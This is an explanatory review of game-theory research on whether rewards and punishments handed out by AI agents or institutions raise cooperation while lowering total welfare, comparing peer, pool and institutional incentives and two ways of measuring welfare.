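# Cooperation versus total welfare when AI agents hand out rewards and punishments

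## The question and the games behind it

In a social dilemma, each member of a group does best by acting in its own interest, whatever the others do, but all of them would be better off if everyone cooperated. The usual example is fishing fleets that empty a shared sea. A common remedy is to reward the members who cooperate or punish those who do not. But rewards and punishments use up resources, so a scheme can make a group more cooperative and still leave it worse off if it uses more than the added cooperation produces. Theorists have studied this possibility mostly with abstract players that represent people or animals. It is less clear whether the same loss occurs when the rewards and punishments come from an AI agent, a program that chooses and carries out actions with little supervision.

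Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a small example in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government. An organisation gives a team of software agents a shared pool of credits that refills once a day. The agents spend the credits on calls to an API, the interface through which one program uses another's services. No agent has a reason to save credits, so each makes a call whenever it helps its own task. The credits run out well before the refill and every task stalls, even those of agents that used few.

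Suppose the organisation now adds another AI agent, which watches the others and either gives bonus credits to those that hold back or takes credits away from those that do not. Holding back becomes more common and the pool lasts longer, but the team may not get more work done. No one can use the credits that the new agent takes away and cancels, and the new agent may use calls of its own to watch the others.

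Versions of the problem already exist in practice. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, point to crawlers that have knocked small code-hosting websites offline by competing to download training data for language models. Reid and colleagues doubt that voluntary restraint can help, because agents that hold back lose out to those that do not. They recommend prices, quotas or rationing that the shared system enforces on everyone.

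### Two games

Most of the theory rests on two simple games. In the public goods game, each of n players decides whether to put an amount c into a common pot. The pot grows by a factor r, the multiplier, and all n players share it equally, whether or not they paid in. Paying in is called cooperating, and keeping the money is called defecting or free-riding. The game requires r to be between 1 and n, so each contribution makes the group richer, but the giver gets back only the fraction r/n of it. This is why Sigmund, Hauert and Nowak (2001), in *Reward and Punishment in Minigames*, call investing nothing the selfish strategy.

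A laboratory experiment with 182 male volunteers, which *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment* describes, used four players, 20 money units each and a multiplier of 1.6. If each player gives either everything or nothing, the payoffs (what the players end up with) are these:

| Players who contribute | Each contributor ends with | Each free-rider ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
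| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

A contributor who switches to free-riding gains 12 units no matter how many others contribute. They get 44 instead of 32 if all the others contribute, and 20 instead of 8 if none do. The switch lowers the group's total by 12 units, because the other three players lose 8 each. If all four follow their own interest, each finishes with 20 units instead of the 32 they would get if everyone contributed.

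The donation game has only two players. Each decides whether to pay a cost c so that the other receives a benefit b, where b is larger than c. With b = 3 and c = 1, two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn nothing. If a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator loses 1 and the defector earns 3. Defecting is again the better choice against either kind of partner, which makes the game a form of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

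Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* that, in a population of N players who all meet one another, a defector's average payoff exceeds a cooperator's by c + b/(N − 1). The c is the cost that the defector saves, and the small second term appears because a cooperator cannot receive its own gift and so has one fewer cooperator to meet. For b = 3, c = 1 and 100 players, the difference is about 1.03. It does not depend on the number of cooperators, and the same is true in the public goods game, so an incentive scheme in either game has a fixed gap to close. This makes the mathematics easier but is a simplification, since in many real dilemmas the temptation to defect depends on what everyone else is doing.

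### Cooperation level and total welfare

The cooperation level is the long-run share of players who cooperate, or of moves that are cooperative. Total welfare, which the papers usually call social welfare, is the sum of all players' payoffs minus everything spent on the incentive scheme. The incentive provider is whoever pays to raise cooperators' payoffs or lower defectors'.

Incentives come in two kinds, depending on who pays. A peer incentive is a reward or punishment that one player gives another at personal cost. In the experiments that Sigmund and colleagues describe, a player pays a fee to fine another, and both the fee and the fine go to the experimenter, so the players as a group lose both. An institutional incentive comes from a body outside the game that has its own budget.

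The effect of a budget depends on the efficiency ratio, which is how much the recipient's payoff changes for each unit the provider spends. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) describes a public goods game in which a language-model agent can spend one token to raise another agent's payoff by 1 token or lower it by 3, so the ratio is 1 for rewards and 3 for punishments. Nguyen and colleagues write a for the ratio of rewards and â for that of punishments. Their θ is the incentive size, the amount the provider spends on each player it rewards or punishes, so a rewarded cooperator gains aθ and a punished defector loses âθ.

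In the four-player game above, cooperation can rise while total welfare falls. Suppose two of the four players contribute, so the cooperation level is 50% and total welfare is 104. An outside body then announces that it will fine free-riders. Each fine costs the body 7 units and, at an efficiency ratio of 3, takes 21 from the free-rider, slightly more than the 20 units by which free-riders were ahead of contributors. One free-rider starts to contribute, while the other carries on and pays the fine. Cooperation rises to 75%, and the players would have 116 units between them before counting the incentives. Subtracting the 21-unit fine and the 7 units the body spent leaves 88, which is 16 less than before the fines were introduced.

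The loss lasts only as long as somebody keeps defecting. If the last free-rider also starts contributing, the body has nobody to fine and total welfare rises to 128, minus the cost of monitoring. Rewarding the contributors instead would have kept the total at 116, because a bonus of 21 for each of the three, at an efficiency ratio of 1, costs the body 63 units and gives the players 63 units. But the body would have needed nine times the budget.

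Total welfare can thus be either 116 or 88 when three out of four contribute, so it cannot be inferred from the cooperation level alone. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) makes the same point about stable outcomes in larger populations. Han, Duong and Perc (2024), in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, found in models of both peer and institutional incentives that the scheme with the most cooperation is often not the one with the highest welfare. They also note that two schemes with equal total welfare may distribute it very differently. Their θ is the effect on the recipient, so a reward costs the provider θ/a, and their figures need converting before they can be compared with those of Nguyen and colleagues.

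In some games, extra cooperation is wasteful even without incentives. Willis and colleagues use one, the collective risk dilemma, in which the group averts a disaster once half of its members contribute. With four players, a contribution of 1 and a benefit of 2 for each player, the group total is 10 if two players contribute and 8 if all four do. In the public goods game and the donation game, however, one more cooperator always adds to the total before incentives. If welfare falls in these two games while cooperation rises, the incentive scheme must be the cause.

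### How behaviour spreads

The models do not assume that players reason their way to the best move. They come from evolutionary game theory, which treats behaviour as something that spreads by imitation. At each step a randomly chosen player looks at another player, compares payoffs, and may copy the other's strategy. The version most of this work uses goes back to Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, and gives the probability of copying as

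1 / (1 + e^(−β × (the other's payoff − one's own payoff))).

The selection intensity β sets how strongly copying depends on the difference in payoffs. At β = 0, the player has a 50% chance of copying, whatever the payoffs. If the other player's payoff is 1 unit higher, the chance of copying is about 52% at β = 0.1, 73% at β = 1, and almost 100% at β = 10. Luck therefore matters more when β is low. In a Prisoner's Dilemma among 20 players, Traulsen and colleagues found that cooperators had a reasonable chance of taking over only when selection was very weak (β = 0.01).

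Weak selection can also make an incentive scheme look more effective than it is. In the peer models of Han and colleagues, two of the three strategies are cooperative. When copying is close to random, all three become about equally common, so the cooperation level is near two thirds even if the incentive doesn't affect anyone's payoff.

If players only imitated each other, everyone in a finite population would eventually use the same strategy and the process would stop. The models therefore add mutation, in which a player occasionally switches to a random strategy. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* explains that when mutations are rare, the population is uniform most of the time, because each new strategy either takes over or dies out before the next one appears. The long-run cooperation level is an average over the possible states, weighted by the share of time the population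 spends in each. Mutation also produces occasional defectors in a cooperative population, so fines never stop entirely.

This can apply to software because people copy one another's set-ups. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users, each of whom ran an assistant based on one of three language models and told it to be either selfish or public-spirited. The models had written their strategies in advance as computer code. The assistants played a public goods game with a multiplier of 2 and no rewards or punishments. Users then copied the model and instruction of more successful users by the rule above, with β = 1 and a small mutation rate. In groups of four, 40% of users ended up with the public-spirited instruction, and welfare reached 65% of the way from the worst possible total to the best. In groups of 64, the figures were 11% and 4%.

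Part of the difference is arithmetic, since a contributor gets back half of what it gives in a group of four but only about 3% in a group of 64. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of contributors, and such groups do well enough for others to copy them. The simulated users cared only about payoffs and could change set-ups without penalty, so the results indicate the direction of imitation's effect but not its size in a real market. As a baseline, copying success tends to erode cooperation in large groups unless some other mechanism is added.

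### Three positions for an AI provider

An AI agent can supply the missing mechanism as one of the players, as an outside body with a budget, or as a planner that sets the rules.

A player contributes or free-rides like everyone else, earns a payoff, and pays for the rewards and punishments it hands out. Its payoff and its spending both count towards total welfare. *Corrupted by Reasoning* describes the weakness of this arrangement as a second-order dilemma, a dilemma about who does the enforcing. A player who contributes but leaves the punishing to others earns more than one who does both. Imitation then favours players who don't punish, and enforcement may fade even while everyone benefits from it.

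An outside body does not have this problem. It earns no payoff in the game, so nobody compares themselves with it or copies it, and it can keep spending until its budget runs out. But it can overspend. Han and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both subtract the body's spending from the players' payoffs, because they reason that cooperation is worth having only if its benefits cover what was spent to produce it. In the API credits example, the budget would be extra credits that the organisation could have spent on something else.

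A planner changes the game by changing its payoffs. Researchers have trained programs to do this since at least *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2018), in which a planning agent learned to set additional incentives for other learning agents by predicting how they would next update their behaviour. The learners defected when left alone and cooperated, with high welfare, when the planner was present, although in some of the games cooperation was unstable once the planner stopped intervening. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also uses a central institution that learns to modify the payoffs of self-interested agents. Like an outside body, these planners add to or subtract from individual payoffs, so total welfare depends heavily on whether the additions are counted as a cost.

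Two rules from *Internal vs. External* (2026), a study of how groups of language-model agents acquire their rules, show how far apart the positions can be. One rule tells an agent to spend a token of its own on punishing any player who contributed less than 10 in the previous round. The other sets a minimum contribution and says that the system will deduct any shortfall automatically, at no cost to any agent. (In the simulation no such system existed. The agents read the rule and decided for themselves whether to obey, which is a reminder that automatic enforcement also needs somebody to build and run it.)

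The answer to the welfare question may therefore depend on who hands out the rewards and punishments. When a player spends 1 token to destroy 3 of a free-rider's, the group loses 4. When an outside body does the same, the total still falls by 4, but 1 of those tokens comes from the body's budget. When a planner moves 3 tokens from the free-rider to the common pot, the only loss is the cost of detecting the shortfall and collecting the tokens.

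## What Sigmund, Hauert and Nowak's model shows

In their 2001 paper, Sigmund, Hauert and Nowak study whether players who merely imitate success will learn to cooperate if they can punish or reward one another. The players do this directly, without an institution, and the researchers never calculate whether a population is better off after subtracting the payoff its members give up to provide these incentives. The paper therefore doesn't show a conflict between cooperation and total welfare, though writers on incentives often credit it with that result. A 2010 paper by Sigmund, Hauert and two other colleagues comes much closer to showing this conflict.

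### Gifts, fines and rewards

The 2001 model is the donation game with a second stage. The benefit, here called a gift, is worth g to the recipient and costs the giver c. After the gifts, each player can pay a fee to fine the other. Sigmund and colleagues illustrate the model with c = 1, g = 3, a fine of 2 and a fee of 1, so the efficiency ratio of punishment is 2. Punishers fine only those who sent them nothing, which leaves four strategies:

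- Cooperating punishers send a gift and fine partners who don't.
- Plain cooperators send a gift and never fine anyone.
- Defecting punishers send nothing, but fine partners who also send nothing.
- Plain defectors neither give nor fine.

With these numbers, a player earns the following from one meeting:

| Player | Against a cooperating punisher | Against a plain cooperator | Against a defecting punisher | Against a plain defector |
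|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating punisher | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Plain cooperator | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Defecting punisher | 1 | 3 | −3 | −1 |
| Plain defector | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0 |

For example, when a cooperating punisher meets a plain defector, the punisher spends 1 on the gift and 1 on the fee and gets nothing back. The defector receives 3 and loses 2 to the fine.

In the second version of the model, rewards replace fines. A player who has received a gift can reward the giver, in which case the player loses 1 and the giver gains 2. This version also has four strategies, with rewarding in place of punishing.

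The population is very large, and how fast a strategy spreads depends on how far its payoff exceeds the average. Chance plays no part in this, but Sigmund, Hauert and Nowak also consider small random shocks that bring back strategies that had died out.

### Why both versions end in defection

Suppose first that players know nothing about their partners. If everyone is a cooperating punisher, each earns 2, and a lone defector earns only 1. But plain cooperators also earn 2, because there is nobody to fine, so their share can drift upwards. Whenever a few defectors appear, punishers pay fees and plain cooperators do not, which reduces the share of punishers a little further.

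Defectors do better than cooperators when fewer than half of the cooperators are punishers, which brings back the second-order dilemma. If 40% are punishers, for example, a defector earns 1 from them and 3 from the rest, an average of 2.2. Defectors then take over, and a lone cooperating punisher among them would earn −2.

Rewards fail more directly. When everybody gives, a player who accepts a gift without rewarding the giver ends up 1 better off than a player who rewards, so rewarding dies out. Giving then lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and brings nothing in return, so it dies out too. Some of the remaining defectors may be willing to reward a gift, but they receive none.

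### What reputation changes

Sigmund and colleagues next let players occasionally learn whether their partner punishes. With a small probability, a cooperator learns that the partner never punishes, and so withholds the gift. With another small probability, a defector learns that the partner does punish, and so sends a gift. Both probabilities are 10% in their example.

A cooperator who doesn't punish now misses a tenth of the gifts from other cooperators, a loss of 0.3 per meeting. Punishers therefore do better than plain cooperators even when there is nobody to fine, and the threat of punishment no longer fades. Any chance of being recognised, however small, has this effect. The population ends up with either cooperating punishers only or plain defectors only, depending on its starting mix. With only these two types present, the paper's formulas imply that cooperation takes over when punishers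 start at more than about 56% of the population. Without reputation they would need 67%, and their success would not last.

In the reward version, reputation leads to a cycle. A defector known to reward gifts sometimes attracts one, so willingness to reward spreads among defectors. Once enough players reward, giving is worthwhile, because the giver loses 1 and gets back 2. But once everyone gives, a player who stops rewarding saves 1 and loses only 0.3 in missed gifts. Rewards disappear, then gifts, and the cycle starts again. The population can stay close to one strategy for a long time before suddenly switching to the next, and even the long-run averages never settle.

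Sigmund, Hauert and Nowak also mention a different learning rule, under which players occasionally switch to whichever strategy would currently give them the highest payoff. Almost every starting point then leads to a stable mixture of all four strategies. With the example's values, only about 22% of players in that mixture send gifts.

Sigmund and colleagues conclude from this contrast that for promoting cooperation "punishing works much better than rewarding", and that reputation is essential in both cases. Hauert (2005) adds in *Reward & Punishment*, a tutorial on the model, that punishment may be enough to sustain cooperation without reputation if players interact only with their neighbours, but that the most cooperative and fair outcomes still require reputation.

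### The payoffs behind the result

Everything above is about the level of cooperation, but total welfare can be calculated from the same payoffs. The table below shows the average payoff per player in a population of cooperating punishers and plain defectors, without reputation.

| Share of cooperating punishers | Average from gifts alone | Average loss to fines and fees | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
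| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One sixth | 0.33 | 0.42 | −0.08 |
| One third | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Two thirds | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| All | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Each time a punisher meets a defector, the fine and the fee together destroy 3 units. These meetings don't happen in a uniform population, so nobody pays fines or fees when everyone cooperates. In a mixed population, the losses can exceed the gains from cooperation. When one sixth of the population cooperates, players are worse off on average than if nobody did.

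The population does not stay there, though. When two thirds of the population are punishers, both types earn 2/3, but this balance is unstable. With slightly more punishers, cooperation takes over, and with slightly fewer, the population returns to defection. The welfare loss in the 2001 model therefore comes from reaching cooperation or from failing to reach it.

Laboratory evidence fits this pattern. Sigmund, Hauert and colleagues (2010), in *Social Control and the Social Contract*, point out that many early experiments with peer punishment ended after a few rounds, and players often earned less in total than without punishment. In a longer experiment, cooperation became so common that players hardly ever punished, and total income was higher.

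Punishment can make the Ultimatum Game fairer, but it can't raise total welfare there. Sigmund and colleagues show that this game is a special case of their model. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. A generous offer corresponds to the gift and a rejection to the fine. A generous offer only moves money from one player to the other, so the total is the same as after a mean offer that the second player accepts, and a rejection reduces the total to zero.

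The ranking of punishment above reward also changes if welfare is the measure. In a population where everyone gives and rewards, each player earns 3, compared with 2 in a population of cooperating punishers, because each reward takes 1 from the player who gives it and adds 2 to the player who receives it. But the rewarding population doesn't last.

In *Incentives and Opportunism*, Hilbe and Sigmund (2010) let players use both kinds of incentive. Imitation also determines whether players are opportunists, meaning that they respond to what they know about a partner's incentives. The winning strategy is to punish defectors and to cooperate unless the partner is known not to use incentives. Rewards help the population reach this strategy, since rewarding cooperators takes little of a player's payoff while they are rare, and punishing defectors takes little once they are rare. In simulations with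 no information about partners, a population of 100 escaped from defection after about 500 mutations when players could reward, and after almost 500,000 when they could only punish.

Punishers then replace the rewarders. A punisher in a rewarding population collects rewards for cooperating, hands out none, and has nobody to fine. With the 2001 numbers, the first such player earns 4 while the others earn about 3. Others copy the strategy, and once everyone has adopted it, each earns 2. Total welfare has fallen by a third, although everyone has cooperated throughout. The size of the fall depends on the efficiency ratio of the reward. In most of their numerical examples, Hilbe and Sigmund set this ratio at 1, which makes a reward a simple transfer, so total welfare does not fall.

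People do not always follow this path. In an experiment reported in *Positive Interactions Promote Public Cooperation* (Rand, Dreber and colleagues, 2009), participants played 50 rounds with the same three partners, and rewarding worked much better than punishing. Hilbe and Sigmund suggest that players who received no reward felt cheated and stopped rewarding that partner. Rewarding thus became a repeated exchange of favours, in which a punisher could not keep collecting rewards without giving any. Their own model excludes such exchanges because its incentives depend only on gifts, not on earlier rewards. The 2001 model has the same restriction, so its conclusion about rewards may not apply to partners who deal with each other repeatedly.

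### A fund that members pay for in advance

*Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010) reports a lasting welfare loss. It compares peer punishment with pool punishment, in which players pay into a punishment fund before the game begins.

Their main example has a population of 100, from which random groups of five play a public goods game. Each contribution of 1 is tripled and split equally among the other four members, so if all five contribute, each gains 2. Anyone can instead stay out of the game and earn 1. After the contributions are in, a peer punisher spends 0.7 per free-rider to fine each one 0.7. A member of the fund pays 0.7 in advance, and each free-rider loses 0.7 for every fund member in the group.

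Members must pay into the fund before they know whether there will be any free-riders, so it costs the same however many players it punishes, including when everyone cooperates. *Social Control and the Social Contract* compares this with a police force, whose upkeep costs money even if nobody commits a crime. When five contributors all pay into the fund, each earns 1.3, compared with 2 for each of five peer punishers, who have nobody to fine. The fund thus reduces welfare by 35% at full cooperation, whereas the 2001 model has no loss in that case.

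Given that cost, it is not obvious why anyone would keep paying. A player who contributes to the common pot but not to the fund would earn 2 in a group with four fund members, which is better than 1.3, and the fund would soon lose its support. The solution is to fine such players as well. This is second-order punishment, and it changes the payoffs of a player whose four partners all belong to the fund:

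- Paying both the contribution and the fund yields 1.3.
- Staying out of the game yields 1.
- Free-riding yields 3 minus a fine of 2.8, or 0.2.
- Contributing without paying into the fund yields 2 minus the same fine, or −0.8.

No player can now gain by leaving. Peer punishers cannot protect themselves this way, because as long as everyone contributes, nobody can tell who would have punished a free-rider. Fund members have to declare themselves beforehand, so anyone who hasn't paid is easy to identify.

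The 2010 paper calculates the share of time the population spends on each strategy in the long run, assuming that players always copy whoever earns more and rarely try anything new. Combining those shares with the payoffs gives the average incomes below. In this model, cooperation means contributing to the common pot.

| Available punishment | Share of time cooperating | Average income |
|---|---|---|
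| None | 25% | 1.00 |
| Peer punishment only | 96% | 1.94 |
| Fund only, without second-order punishment | 43% | 1.04 |
| Fund only, with second-order punishment | 100% | 1.30 |
| Both, without second-order punishment | 97% | 1.95 |
| Both, with second-order punishment | 100% | 1.30 |

In the last two rows, cooperation rises slightly while income falls by a third. The authors also report that average income falls when the fund takes over, and summarise the result as "Efficiency is traded for stability." With peer punishment, plain contributors occasionally drift in, defectors follow them, and cooperation collapses until punishers re-establish it. The fund prevents these collapses, but they take up so little time in this example that preventing them adds very little to average income. The fund would match the income under peer punishment only if membership cost about 0.05 instead of 0.7.

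The fund's stability matters more when players experiment often. In simulations in the paper's supplement, peer punishment stops sustaining cooperation once about 1% of strategy changes are random. Most players then stay out of the game and earn 1. The fund sustains cooperation at much higher rates of experimentation, and its members earn up to 1.3, so it improves both cooperation and welfare in those conditions.

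Both forms of punishment also depend on players being able to opt out. If everyone has to take part, free-riders dominate in the long run under either form, and a population of free-riders can't easily move away from free-riding on its own. When players can opt out, not playing becomes more attractive than free-riding. Small groups of contributors can then form and do well, which gives punishment a new chance to spread.

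*An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012) tested the model with groups of five people playing for money. Contributing cost €0.50, as did paying into the fund, which the experimenters called the police. In groups that had only the fund, introducing second-order punishment raised cooperation and lowered average earnings by about a third. When groups had both the fund and peer punishment, a majority paid into the fund in 87.5% of the last ten rounds, and peer punishment almost vanished. People thus supported the fund even though they would have earned more without it.

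The size of that loss is weak evidence about real institutions, because the experimenters set the price of the punishment fund. If everybody contributed and nobody paid for punishment, each player could earn €1.05 per round. If everybody also paid into the fund, each could earn at most €0.55, and the actual average was about €0.51. Traulsen and colleagues explain that they could have made the fund cheap enough to be highly efficient, but kept it expensive to find out whether people would choose a stable arrangement over a more profitable one.

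The fund is the closer precedent for the institutional trade-off, but its members finance it themselves. Each pays the same amount whether there are many free-riders or none. Han, Duong and Perc (2024) model an outside body that pays for each player it rewards or punishes, so the scheme's cost depends on how many players cooperate.

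## Models in which more cooperation means lower total welfare

Han, Duong and Perc calculate both cooperation and total welfare, first for players who reward or punish each other and then for an outside body that does it for them. Their game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, in a population of 50. Two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn 0. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Each extra cooperator therefore adds 1 to the population's total. But a defector earns about 1.04 more than a cooperator on average, and an incentive has to close that gap before imitation favours cooperation.

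### Equal cooperation, unequal welfare

In the peer models, the population contains plain cooperators, defectors and one type of enforcer. Enforcers cooperate and also give up some of their own payoff to punish defectors in one version or reward cooperators in the other. Punishment usually led to more cooperation than reward but lower welfare. As the efficiency ratio (the effect on the target per unit of payoff the enforcer gives up) increased, welfare tended to fall with punishment and rise with reward.

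Part of the advantage of rewards over punishments has nothing to do with cooperation. Suppose copying is so close to random that all three types are equally common, and that an enforcer spends 1 unit on each incentive. The cooperation level is then two thirds whichever incentive is used. Without incentives, the average player would earn 0.67 per meeting. Punishments with a ratio of 1 reduce this to 0.44, and punishments with a ratio of 3 reduce it to 0.22, because each one destroys more. Rewards with a ratio of 1 leave the average at 0.67, and rewards with a ratio of 3 raise it to 1.11, because each unit spent gives the recipient three.

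An outside body changes the payoff gap between cooperators and defectors equally whether it rewards cooperators or punishes defectors by a given amount. Imitation depends only on this gap, so both schemes produce the same level of cooperation. However, Han, Duong and Perc found that, at equal efficiency, rewards gave positive welfare over a much wider range of conditions.

The table below shows this calculation, using their payoffs, an efficiency ratio of 1, a selection intensity of 0.1 and rare mutations. The impact is the amount the recipient gains or loses.

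| Impact | Cooperation level | Welfare per player with rewards | Welfare per player with punishments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 0.07 | −0.87 |
| 1.04 | 50% | 0.50 | −0.54 |
| 1.2 | 69% | 0.69 | −0.07 |
| 1.6 | 94% | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 99% | 0.99 | 0.95 |

With rewards at this ratio, the body's spending only transfers payoff, and welfare rises in step with cooperation. With punishments, each remaining defector lowers total welfare by twice the impact, because the fine and the body's spending each subtract that amount. Welfare is negative while defectors are common. At an impact of 1.04, it would be slightly negative even if punishing required no spending by the body. Once nearly everyone cooperates, the two schemes give almost the same welfare.

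The table also shows that welfare can fall when incentives are too weak. An impact of 0.5 raises cooperation from under 1% to 7%, and with punishments welfare drops from about zero to −0.87. At that level, an institution pays for many fines but changes very little behaviour. Quadrupling the impact would bring it close to the best possible result.

Han, Duong and Perc also found that a moderate impact often gives higher welfare than the largest one. For rewards with an efficiency ratio of 0.7, the best impact was about 1.2, with cooperation near 50%. For punishments with a ratio of 3, the best impact was about 1.6, with cooperation near 80%. (These cooperation levels are lower than those in the table, which depend on the chosen selection intensity and on mutations being rare.) At the best reward, the body spends about 1.7 on each cooperator to deliver 1.2, losing about 0.5. That loss is about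 half of what a cooperator adds to total welfare, and a larger reward would increase it.

These rounded figures imply welfare of roughly 0.24 per player for the reward and 0.37 for the punishment, so an efficient punishment can produce more welfare than an inefficient reward. Punishment also has an optimal fine only if defectors keep appearing. If mutations are very rare, a heavy enough fine almost eliminates defection, so the body hardly ever has to impose it, and welfare keeps approaching 1 as the fine grows. If mutation keeps producing defectors, each increase in the fine destroys more of their payoff and eventually deters few additional defectors.

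### The size of the best incentive

Nguyen and colleagues look for the best incentive with algebra instead of simulation. Two strategies compete, cooperation and defection. If an institution spends θ on rewarding each cooperator, the long-run cooperation level is

1 / (1 + e^(−β(N − 1)(δ + aθ))).

Here δ is a cooperator's payoff minus a defector's before any incentive, which is −(c + b/(N − 1)) in the donation game. The reward adds aθ to this difference. When δ + aθ = 0, cooperators and defectors earn the same and the cooperation level is 50%.

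In a large population, cooperation changes abruptly around that point. With 100 players, b = 2, c = 1, a = 0.8 and β = 1, a reward of 1.2 gives 0.3% cooperation, 1.275 gives 50%, and 1.35 gives 99.7%. A body that slightly underestimates the gap could therefore spend heavily and get very little cooperation. Such errors are less serious when imitation is weaker. With β = 0.1, the same rewards give about 36%, 50% and 64%.

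The formula for total welfare has two factors. For the donation game, it is

(expected number of cooperators, added up over time) × (b − c + (a − 1)θ).

The second factor is the net value of one cooperator, which is the b − c that cooperation creates, plus the reward's value to the cooperator minus its cost to the institution. At a = 1 the reward's value equals its cost, so the reward affects welfare only by changing how many players cooperate.

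Nguyen and colleagues prove that when a reward loses some value on the way to its recipient, the reward θ that maximises welfare is either zero or close to −δ/a, the size that just cancels the gain from defecting. In the second case, its distance from −δ/a shrinks in proportion to 1/(aβ), where a higher selection intensity β makes imitation more sensitive to payoffs. In their numerical example with a = 0.8, the best reward is zero when β is low. Past a critical β, it jumps to a positive value and then quickly approaches −δ/a.

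Whether rewarding cooperation raises total welfare also depends on a, the fraction of spending that reaches the recipients. The critical value of a is (c(N − 1) + b)/(Nb), or roughly c/b in a large population. At this value, a reward that just closes the payoff gap between cooperators and defectors wastes exactly as much as a cooperator adds. With b = 2, c = 1 and 100 players, the critical value is about 0.5, so a body that loses more than half of its spending in delivery can't make the population better off by rewarding cooperation.

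If a is greater than 1, each unit of spending creates more than one unit of payoff, and welfare eventually rises without limit as the reward grows. The best policy is then to hand out as much as possible, even after everyone cooperates. This result follows directly from the assumption about a, which is a reason to be careful with any welfare comparison in which rewards multiply the money spent on them.

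The best punishment in this analysis is again either zero or close to the size that cancels the gain from defecting. Nguyen and colleagues found that it was usually zero unless the benefit of cooperation was exceptionally large compared with its cost. Their example of worthwhile punishment uses b = 5 and c = 0.2, a ratio of 25. They also prove that when rewards and punishments have the same efficiency and the same effect on recipients, rewards give higher welfare at every size as long as the efficiency exceeds a certain minimum. For 100 players, that minimum is about 0.09, so rewards would give higher welfare than punishments even if 90% of the money spent on them were lost.

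That result is much stronger than Han, Duong and Perc's and hard to reconcile with the table above, in which punishment costs almost nothing once nearly everyone cooperates. The results differ because the two papers add up welfare differently.

### Two ways of adding up welfare

Han, Duong and Perc calculate total welfare as a long-run average. They weight every possible population by its share of time, including those in which everyone cooperates or everyone defects, as they do for the cooperation level.

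Nguyen and colleagues start with one cooperator in a population of defectors in half of the cases, and one defector in a population of cooperators in the other half. They add up the welfare at every step until all players use the same strategy. The sum therefore leaves out populations in which everyone cooperates or everyone defects.

The next table shows the results of both methods for 100 players, b = 2, c = 1, β = 1 and rewards with a = 1. The long-run averages assume rare mutations. The sums come from Nguyen and colleagues' formula.

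| Reward per cooperator | Cooperation level | Long-run average welfare | Sum over mixed populations | Average steps until uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 35,300 | 759 |
| 1.02 | 50% | 50 | 51,800 | 1,035 |
| 1.06 | 98% | 98 | 52,000 | 1,029 |
| 2 | 100% | 100 | 41,000 | 767 |
| 4 | 100% | 100 | 32,300 | 596 |

Both measures rise until the reward reaches about 1.06. After that, the long-run average levels off at 100, because everyone already cooperates and a larger reward only increases the transfer. The sum, however, falls by more than a third. Its peak is the single peak that Nguyen and colleagues prove for a = 1, but no player is worse off at larger rewards.

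The sum falls because larger rewards make a lone cooperator's strategy spread faster and a lone defector disappear sooner, which leaves fewer steps to add together. Dividing each sum by the number of steps gives the average welfare per step in the mixed populations. This average rises with each increase in the reward in the table, from about 46 with no reward to 54 with a reward of 4.

Nguyen and colleagues took this way of counting from earlier work on how to steer a population as cheaply as possible. It makes sense for costs, because an institution that pays only until the population has settled spends less when the change is faster. But the benefits of cooperation continue after that point, and leaving them out makes a fast success count as a loss.

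The same problem affects the results for other efficiencies. When a is above 1 and selection is strong enough, Nguyen and colleagues find that welfare rises, falls and then rises again as the reward grows. The dip disappears in the long-run average because the cooperation level and the net value of a cooperator both increase with the reward.

When part of each reward is wasted, the best reward depends on how welfare is measured. With a = 0.8 and the other values as before, the sum is highest at a reward of about 1.27, where the cooperation level is 43%, while the long-run average is highest at about 1.35, where the cooperation level is 99.7%. These rewards differ by only 6%, so the theorem about −δ/a gives roughly the right reward size for both measures. But behaviour changes abruptly in this range, so long-run welfare is 32 at the smaller reward and 73 at the larger one.

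Whether rewards or punishments rank higher also depends on the measure. The following figures are for the same population when both have an efficiency of 0.8 and an impact of 1.2, which is enough to make nearly everyone cooperate.

| Scheme | Long-run average welfare | Sum over mixed populations |
|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 0 | 35,300 |
| Rewards | 70 | 35,500 |
| Punishments | 100 | −77,800 |

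Punishment ranks first by one measure and last by the other. When everyone cooperates, a rewarding institution has to pay every player, while a punishing one pays nobody. The sum excludes this state and counts only the transition, when there are still many defectors to fine. Rewards take the population from general defection to general cooperation, but the sum is barely better with them than with no intervention.

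The omission can also make punishment look better than it is. If fines are too small to change behaviour, the population spends nearly all its time in a state where everyone defects and the institution punishes everyone. The sum also leaves out this state, so it understates the harm that weak punishments do.

In the long-run average, at equal efficiency and equal impact, rewards lead to higher welfare than punishments whenever the efficiency ratio exceeds 2p − 1, where p is the cooperation level. Rewards therefore always do better if the ratio is 1 or more. Punishments do better once cooperation passes 90% at a ratio of 0.8, or 75% at a ratio of 0.5. The rule holds for any mutation rate because both schemes' costs change linearly with the number of cooperators.

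It also weakens the claim that punishment is worthwhile only when cooperation is extremely valuable. In the example above, b = 2 and c = 1, so b/c is 2 instead of 25, and an effective punishment still raises long-run welfare from 0 to 100.

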